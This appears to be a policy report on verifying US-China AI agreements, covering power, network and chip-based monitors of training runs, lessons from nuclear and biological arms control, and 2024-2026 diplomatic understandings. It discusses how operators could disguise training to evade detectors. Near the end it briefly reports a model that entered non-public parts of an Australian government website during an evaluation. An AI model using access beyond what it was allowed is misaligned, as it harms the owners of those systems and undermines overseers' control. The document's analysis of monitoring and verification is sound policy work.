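In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that doesn't need examples of cheating, using an H200 GPU. The inspector records the chip's supply current during permitted work, then looks for departures from that recording. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds. However, it can fail without warning if the operator manages to include some training in the original recording.

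It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is tolerable on a single chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate. Inspectors could also wait until many chips trigger alarms at once, but an experiment on one chip can't show how well that would work.

A meter on the power supply of the whole building would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter, which detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to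 267%. If this held for large models, a 10^25 run would need 6,200 to 11,700 chips instead of 3,200, and satellites might then have a chance of seeing the site.

### Watching the network

Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, and the finished model has to be sent out of the building for anyone elsewhere to use it. Inspectors could monitor both kinds of traffic.

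*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes a hash, a short code that changes if the data does, of all traffic entering and leaving an AI cluster. The device sends inspectors only the hash, and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later demand a random sample of the data and check it against the hashes in a secure facility without reading it. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. Each side can watch the other's part of the device through passive optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor that the other may have tampered with.

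The device is meant to keep the results of a secret training run from leaving the site, but it wouldn't stop the run or detect it directly. It relies on guards and cameras to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk. The device is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow ones outside it. Sending text to customers needs little bandwidth, whereas ordinary training across many sets needs a lot. They consider this one of the more promising ideas, partly because it needs only small changes to existing equipment.

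A limit on bandwidth between training sites is less effective against newer training methods, which exchange data less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model whose training sites synchronised once every 38 minutes. If each exchange sends one byte per parameter, the average is about 35 megabits a second, which a home internet connection can handle. A frontier model would need more, but the limit would still have to be very low to stop this kind of training.

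### Records made by the chip

The chip has the most complete information about what it computes. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would run only approved system software and sign a certificate for each job stating which code and data produced which model. Many chips already have some of the necessary features, such as confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic.

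It is doubtful that governments could rely on security features built into chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module made by Intel. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities newly discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Software updates often can't fix a hardware flaw, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. A government would also have to trust chips that its rival, or its rival's suppliers, may have designed.

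Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the features already on leading chips, which they think governments could start using quickly. They agree that new features would take several years to reach a useful share of the world's chips. Scher and Thiergart share the doubts about existing chips, which they consider probably insecure against the most capable states. This is the safer assumption for a treaty between the United States and China.

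### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can check a developer's account of its training by repeating part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a hash of each. The inspectors later choose two consecutive copies at random and repeat the training that supposedly turned one into the other. The result won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the inspectors have to allow for small differences. A developer may be able to invent a training history that passes, and Baker and colleagues list further tests to catch this as an open research problem.

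The repeated training would involve the developer's most valuable secrets, so it would have to take place somewhere both governments trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The developer's government would control everything that leaves the building, while the inspectors would make sure the computers inside are sound. Governments could not order such a data centre today because it still requires research.

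Checking declared work, even perfectly, misses anything the developer leaves out. Inspectors would therefore check whether the declared work adds up to all the time the chips were running. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips of the H100's speed for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, but tells inspectors that they reached only 38.7%. The difference of 1.3 percentage points amounts to about 10^25 operations, enough for the hidden run in the first calculation. Engineers can easily disagree by more than 1.3 points about how efficiently a cluster should run. Baker and colleagues accept that methods based on outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors.

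### Whistleblowers and interviews

Large projects involve many people who could report a violation. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and ran the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%, compared with 10% for a team of ten.

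The chances that individual workers will expose a secret project are not independent, because a state can choose loyal people and watch them all. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its full scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention 17 years earlier.

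To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that asking for one doesn't attract attention. They also suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Staff could review some of their employer's declarations in confidence and say whether they are true. Inspectors could also interview staff who have no intention of reporting anything and compare their answers.

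These programmes could begin now and cover every kind of violation, including hidden data centres. They may become less effective as AI takes over research work, because fewer people will know what a company is doing. A few technicians would still have to maintain the chips. Parshall estimates that one or two could look after all 130 of the small clusters in a 10^26 run, although electricians and staff at the host businesses might also notice something odd.

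### Disagreements about readiness

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements even very soon. Most of the technology in their survey needs years of development, but they argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without it. Harack and colleagues look for methods that wouldn't expose secrets, so they consider rules on data-centre computation unverifiable today. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Until then, verification would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could depend mainly on those.

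Estimates differ most for devices outside the chip. Harack and colleagues think companies might design, build and install them in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another for production and installation. Their estimate is longer partly because they have a more demanding device in mind, a tamper-proof case around each chip, whereas the shorter estimate could apply to equipment on a building's network. But Baker and colleagues note that precise monitoring may need a sensor or tap for every chip, which means millions of them. The longer estimate seems more realistic for a treaty that covers most of the world's AI chips.

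Work since mid-2025 has made the sensors more credible. The power experiments used real measurements and attempts at disguise, but only on single chips. The study of a whole building was a simulation, and the network device has not yet been built. None of this work shows that the methods work in an operating data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it has numerical goals for doing so. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also has timeliness goals, based on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium,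 three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is the compute needed to train a forbidden model. A diverted 8 kg of plutonium stays 8 kg however long somebody keeps it, but chips produce more compute the longer they run. So 400 H100s that go missing for two years are about as serious as 3,200 that go missing for 90 days or 32,000 for nine days. A detection goal for AI would therefore have to combine a number of chips with a length of time, and negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

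A small percentage error can leave a large amount of plutonium or a large number of AI chips unaccounted for. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, it can't account for 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An error of 1% in a count of 20.2 million AI chips is about 200,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in two weeks.

Good accounts also don't reveal what a country never declared. In the 1980s the IAEA found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium, partly at a site the inspectors visited. The inspectors learned of this only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, under which countries provide more information and inspectors can visit more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to look for particles of enriched uranium,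 which may stay there for years. Once the owner erases an AI chip's memory, the chip holds no comparable trace of what it computed.

For timeliness, Parshall proposes finding a hidden run within two years. The reasoning is that better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would let a later run overtake any that lasted much longer. If these improve by 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which assumes that a treaty has slowed progress, the longest run worth starting lasts

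1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years.

At today's pace of progress, a forbidden training run would take about four and a half months. A government with more chips could finish much sooner.

On Parshall's assumptions about the US grid, a faster run would be about as easy to find before it ended as a slower one. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days needs about 100 small clusters instead of 13, so inspectors would still need only about 28,000 random visits a year for a 95% chance of finding a cluster. But they might not find one until the last week, and to have the same chance within the first 30 days, they would need about 84,000 visits a year.

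Inspectors have to detect a forbidden training run before it is complete, because the finished model is easy to copy. A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send in 11 minutes. The copies are ready to use, and seizing the chips doesn't remove them. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, can be locked up again if inspectors recover it, and a thief who keeps it still has to make a bomb from it.

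Late detection also weakens deterrence. Parshall uses a standard condition from the theory of inspections, in which a rational government complies if

P × penalty > (1 − P) × gain,

where P is its chance of getting caught. If the gain from a secret model is worth nine times the penalty, inspectors need a P above 90%. The condition assumes that a government that gets caught loses the gain. If it has already copied the model, it keeps the gain either way, and it complies only if P × penalty > gain. With a gain nine times the penalty, even certain detection would not deter it.

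## Why states resist inspection and dispute how much is enough

Many methods for detecting a forbidden training run work only if the suspected government lets people or instruments into its data centres. Even a government that is complying may refuse, because the inspectors could learn things that would help a rival in a war or an arms race.

### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rival states seldom agree to limit their arms, even though they could keep the same balance of power and save money if both held back. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman, who are political scientists, think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, can't be the whole story, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

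In their model, one state (the host) might build a new weapon in secret and the other tries to detect it. The host complies only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, this means

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and all of it can go to rewarding the host. G is the host's gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

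With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the host complies if τ is at least 22%. If the weapon is worth 80 to the host instead of 40, τ must be at least 67%.

Security limits how much inspection states can accept, because inspections that raise the chance of detection, τ, may also reveal where the host's defences are weak. Beyond some point, the inspecting state would do better to attack the host or out-arm it than to keep the agreement. Suppose inspections reach that point when τ is 40%. If the weapon is worth 40, both states can accept any τ between 22% and 40%. If it is worth 80, no level of inspection is acceptable to both, even though both would gain from a deal that worked. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a lasting advantage is closer to the second case.

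Inspections are unnecessary if satellites and spies already give a high enough τ. In the model, the temptation to cheat blocks an agreement only because inspections reveal more than compliance. If they revealed nothing else, inspectors could watch everything, and the other state would respond to cheating at least as quickly as it would have responded to open arming without a deal. The two states could then always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

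### The evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, nearly all the obstructed visits were to sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, the agency that hid weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

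The Iraq case explains well why a state with nothing to hide might still block inspectors. Full access might not have prevented the war, though, because the US government had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships, which they could count without inspectors, but not armies or air forces. Inspections on land could have worked, since Allied inspectors had already supervised Germany's disarmament. Britain refused them because they would have shown how few military supplies it had, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain wanted to hide this weakness from France as much as from its enemies, because France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and the British feared the French would learn that it was worth little.

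Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could have avoided inspections by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have had to tell a tank factory from a tractor factory, but the ban would have badly damaged the civilian economy. A cap on every large training run, whatever its purpose, is a milder version of the same idea.

In the early 1980s the United States wanted the treaty on intermediate-range missiles to allow inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections at their own plants either. The later talks settled on much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. After a change of leadership in Moscow, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals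 resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that such political upheaval can make arms control possible (summarised in New Books Network, 2026).

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since most of these rivals also had other reasons to keep arming.

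### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. They use two variables. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how deeply the armed forces and the economy have integrated the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets the inspectors would see. They classified 24 military technologies, including the following:

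| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Long-range missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on these missiles, but the Soviet Union launched its satellites with the same rockets and from the same sites. The United States wanted to inspect both missile and space facilities, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known launch pads, so the first strategic arms agreement,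 in 1972, needed no inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that success, while Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the missiles mattered separately. The two changes happened within a few years of each other, so this case can't show which mattered more.

In biotechnology, by contrast, Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. The factory around it may also be full of trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons.

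The 24 technologies don't include AI data centres, because Vaynman and Volpe left out components and means of production. They predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", since military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be everywhere. But a rule covering all large training runs wouldn't require inspectors to tell military from civilian systems. If power measurements can identify training, data centres would no longer belong in the worst group and would be more like warships and aircraft.

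Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, notes that the same computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors checking a training run could therefore learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests, but seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In 1958, experts from both sides estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look like a five-kiloton explosion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some of these ambiguous tremors. A team would fly low over an area of perhaps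 700 to 800 square kilometres, search the ground for radioactive debris, and drill if necessary.

Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* shows how each side changed the number of inspections it proposed. In August 1960 the Americans suggested 20 a year and the Soviets offered three. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans were proposing seven, and the Soviets were again offering two or three.

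The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records American and Soviet negotiators arguing about how to justify an inspection quota. The Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko asked for specific values. William Foster, who led the American side, said the quota depended on how many seismic events remained unidentified, but he doubted there was an exact formula and added that "political judgments of course came into play". Fedorenko replied that the United States had already halved its number, which suggested to him that the earlier one had no foundation.

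Foster had a practical argument against accepting only three inspections a year. The Americans would need to save one until nearly the end of the year to deter late cheating, which would leave only two for the other months. He also offered restrictions to protect Soviet secrets, such as having Soviet observers accompany the inspectors. His counterpart Semyon Tsarapkin still insisted that two or three were enough. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that there was also a dispute within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections it needed.

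Neither number could settle much. For example, suppose 50 ambiguous events happen in a year and inspectors always recognise a nuclear test if they visit the right place.

| Situation | Chance of catching a test with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One secret test, sites chosen at random | 6% | 14% |
| Five secret tests, sites chosen at random | 28% | 55% |
| One secret test, after intelligence narrows the 50 events to 10 | 30% | 70% |

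Inspectors would need 25 random visits for an even chance of catching a single test. Three visits guided by good intelligence would do better than seven without it. A country developing a new weapon would probably want to run a series of tests, and against a series, seven inspections are clearly more useful than three. But seismology can't determine whether a 55% chance of catching such a series is enough.

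In July, Khrushchev indicated that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, and their governments signed a treaty 21 days later, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from outside. Both superpowers continued testing underground for decades. The outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, because the governments banned only the tests they could monitor on their own.

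### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher gives politics a larger role than Coe and Vaynman do. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), she argues that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want an agreement and believe they can accept the drawbacks. Talks can fail because rivals design verification as a contest, which increases the pressure to spy or cheat. They can also fail because opponents of limits make the real difficulties worse to block a deal.

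One such difficulty was that a country might explode a bomb inside a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. In Daley's account, opponents of a test ban in Washington assumed that the geology was favourable and that nobody would notice the digging, and they treated any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other evidence. The effect was real, but its existence didn't settle how much risk to accept. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security*, goes further and accuses the opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring.

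Supporters of arms control can be too lenient in turn. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers some support for this, since in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it but did not leave until 2019.

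Coe and Vaynman reply to Gallagher that politicians fight over verification only because the trade-off between verification and secrecy is severe. If inspections revealed no secrets, they argue, governments could agree to enough of them to satisfy the hawks. However, Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily, so better inspections would not have changed that administration's mind.

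The two governments also disagreed about what verification was for. According to a study published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Americans considered promises to disarm empty without assurance of control, while the Soviets regarded monitoring without disarmament as little different from espionage. The Soviet objection could also apply to an AI agreement that only required governments to declare their training runs, since such an agreement would provide monitoring without disarmament.

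Negotiators would have to decide how small a secret AI training run inspectors must be able to detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how quickly. Researchers can estimate the cost of each choice, but a government that doesn't want an agreement can always ask for a higher probability of detection.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and it still has none. Satellites were little help. Chayes (2021) notes in *Arms Control and Verification* that analysing a laboratory's contents would have required cooperation that East and West did not have. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not establish that the anthrax had come from a military laboratory until relations improved.

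In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, routine visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. By 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. That July the United States rejected it, and the negotiations collapsed.

The American delegation argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. The first objection is a reason for more intrusive inspection, while the second is a reason for less. Coe and Vaynman describe this situation, in which revealing cheating requires more inspection than a government will accept.

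There were other causes. Drug companies feared that inspectors would take their trade secrets. The United States was running secret biodefence projects that inspectors might have asked awkward questions about. In one, it built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Iran and some other countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, but Western governments refused. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms-control treaties in general. The technology made all these disputes harder to settle, but nobody can say whether a more sympathetic American government would have accepted the text.

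AI would bring similar disputes. Its developers have trade secrets, its military uses are often classified, and China already objects to American export controls.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size. Each government fears what the other might infer from the monitoring data, so it restricts the data. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

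AI could speed up this cycle, because software that finds a forbidden training run can also find secrets. If inspectors receive a yes or no each week about whether a cluster is training a large model, after a year they will know roughly when the developer started and finished training each one. They could combine this with satellite images, job advertisements and records of chip purchases, and store the data to analyse later with better AI. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor "can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

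Better monitoring technology makes a deal easier if it improves detection faster than it improves spying. Suppose inspectors need at least 5 units of access to detect a forbidden run, and the host will tolerate up to 6. New software then doubles what each unit reveals about compliance, so the inspectors need only 2.5 units. If the software also triples what they can infer about other secrets, the host will tolerate only 2, and a deal is no longer possible. If it increases those inferences by only half, the host will tolerate 4, which leaves more room for a deal than before. Daley doesn't estimate how fast either detection or spying will improve.

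Past experience is mixed. Spy satellites improved both detection and spying, yet they made agreements easier, partly because each superpower was already photographing the other and an agreement revealed little more. The test-ban talks also count against the idea that doubt keeps raising the standard. The United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven as seismology improved, though this wasn't enough for a deal. Iraq supports Daley better, since the fear of spying led to obstruction, which raised suspicion and then led to demands for more access.

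*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) compares new technologies in the same way. Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely because they observe from outside. But she expects AI tools to make agreements less likely, because the inspected state can't tell what the software will learn from its data, and the inspecting state won't want to explain how it works. This is a forecast, as no arms-control agreement had used such tools when she wrote.

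The danger Daley identifies is real, but the history does not show that better monitoring usually has this effect. The effect seems most likely when monitoring happens inside the host's facilities and nobody can limit what the data reveals.

### Ways to reveal less

Vaynman compares a human inspector with a fixed camera. The host can choose where the inspector goes and can take away any notes, but can't control which way the inspector looks or check what the inspector remembers. With a camera, the host can control the view and the level of detail. Much of the work on less intrusive inspection aims to give the host similar control over inspectors.

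**Managed access** lets the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the inspectors to a random selection of rooms, and ask them to test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

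The convention's inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections at declared chemical plants, and companies have not lost trade secrets on the scale some feared. However, no government appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how managed access would work at a secret military site whose owner had something to hide. The United States has also weakened the rules at home. Its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

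In a data centre, the host could similarly cover screens and let inspectors count chips in randomly chosen rooms. But inspectors have no test, comparable to a chemical one, that shows only whether a forbidden training run has taken place.

Cryptographic methods could in principle let states prove compliance without exposing their secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 the researchers Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for checking that a warhead is genuine. Suppose inspectors shine neutrons at a real warhead, and 300 reach one detector and 700 reach another. If the host had secretly preloaded the detectors with 700 and 300 counts, both would read 1,000. The inspectors would learn that the warhead is genuine but not what is inside it. A fake that let through 400 and 600 would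 give readings of 1,100 and 900.

The host could cheat by preloading 600 and 400 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which on one they know to be real. A set prepared for the fake has an even chance of ending up on the real warhead, where it would give the wrong total. After five rounds, a cheating host has a 3% chance of escaping detection. Researchers have tested the idea on metal cubes, but no treaty has used it.

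An AI developer could publish a code that commits it to a particular model, then prove that a training run of the declared size produced that model, without revealing the model or the data. Such proofs have typically taken many times as much computation as the work they verify, which is a serious problem for a run of 10^26 operations. Methods that need less computation rely on secure hardware, which Baker and colleagues think states can still bypass. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that this would work across a whole agreement and against a hostile state.

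Governments could also begin joint technical work before they negotiate. The Group of Scientific Experts, a body of seismologists and other specialists from many countries, started meeting in Geneva in 1976 to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Its members exchanged and analysed seismic data in three large international trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The group kept working through the early 1980s, when governments weren't negotiating a test ban. When governments did negotiate one, between 1994 and 1996, much of the monitoring system was ready. The resulting network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

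The group showed that rivals can agree on the technical facts before they agree on a treaty. But the test-ban negotiations had to wait for the end of the Cold War, and the treaty has still not entered into force, so the group's work doesn't show that technical agreement leads to a treaty. Secrecy was also less of an obstacle for the group, because seismology was already an open science and a seismometer reveals little about the country that hosts it. Tests of AI monitoring would involve chips and software that companies keep secret.

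Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in short cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises, because AI changes too fast for a 20-year project. Unofficial work has helped before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, two years before the two governments measured each other's explosions. A similar AI exercise could show whether Daley is right by measuring how often a monitoring device catches forbidden training and how much it reveals about a developer's secrets.

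## Agreements that do not need a definition of superintelligence

Since 2024 the United States and China have reached four understandings about AI without agreeing on what superintelligence is or whether anyone can build it. None of the four limits AI development. Proposals ranging from advance notice of training runs to threats of sabotage also avoid, or appear to avoid, the need for a definition.

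### What the United States and China have agreed

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as mostly "setting up the table", with no concrete outcome. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

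The 2024 wording covers a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons but not the job of judging whether a warning of attack is real. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, had that job in September 1983, when a warning system reported five approaching American missiles and he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Software could take over that job, and a leader with ten minutes to decide might then have little to go on except the software's assessment.

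Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they had agreed to hold talks between the two governments. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Bessent described something more specific, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

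The next step came during trade talks in New York on 20 September, when Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xinhua's trade report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end. According to 秦's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Days later, at the Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to the regular dialogue and the incident channel. In its account of the summit, China added that AI "must be kept under human control", which Lonergan sees as an echo of the 2024 nuclear wording.

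The fourth understanding came from their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, AsiaOne reports, he described the agreement as a rule that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

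Bessent's descriptions would each cover a different set of weapons. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision might forbid these guns, but a rule about major actions probably would not. If the rule covered only launching an operation, an officer could order an attack and let a thousand drones choose their own targets.

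### Whether the dialogue met in November

According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date.

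No official statement or news agency report appears to confirm a separate November session. The governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the exchange they promised. Bessent said on 10 November that the summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If officials discussed model testing in Shenzhen, they have not published the results.

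BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports in its opening summary that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, but the interview it quotes supports a weaker claim. Trump told NBC that the two had talked about "SI", his name for all AI, and that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", by which, according to BigGo Finance, he meant the definition of "minimum". He could also have meant the definition of superintelligence, but nothing in the quoted words shows that the leaders discussed machines far beyond human ability.

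### Confidence without limits

Lonergan classes these steps as voluntary confidence-building measures, not arms control, and thinks they could reduce the risk of a war that neither side intended. Both governments want to win the AI competition, and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But they can take such measures without giving up any capability, and both worry about AI's part in decisions on nuclear weapons. In 2021 China warned in an official paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

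Lonergan also points out that China sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, a concern with no American equivalent. Chinese officials might therefore want to use the incident channel to report, or complain about, a foreign chatbot that spreads banned political material, while American officials would probably consider that material free speech.

Neither the United States nor China has defined an "incident". EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States would have had to tell China, because an American model had entered a foreign government's system, but that government was not China's and the harm seems to have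 been small.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November US-China AI talks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control, how soon a country must report, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. A Chinese source close to the negotiations told the account that the September talks had been too short for such details.

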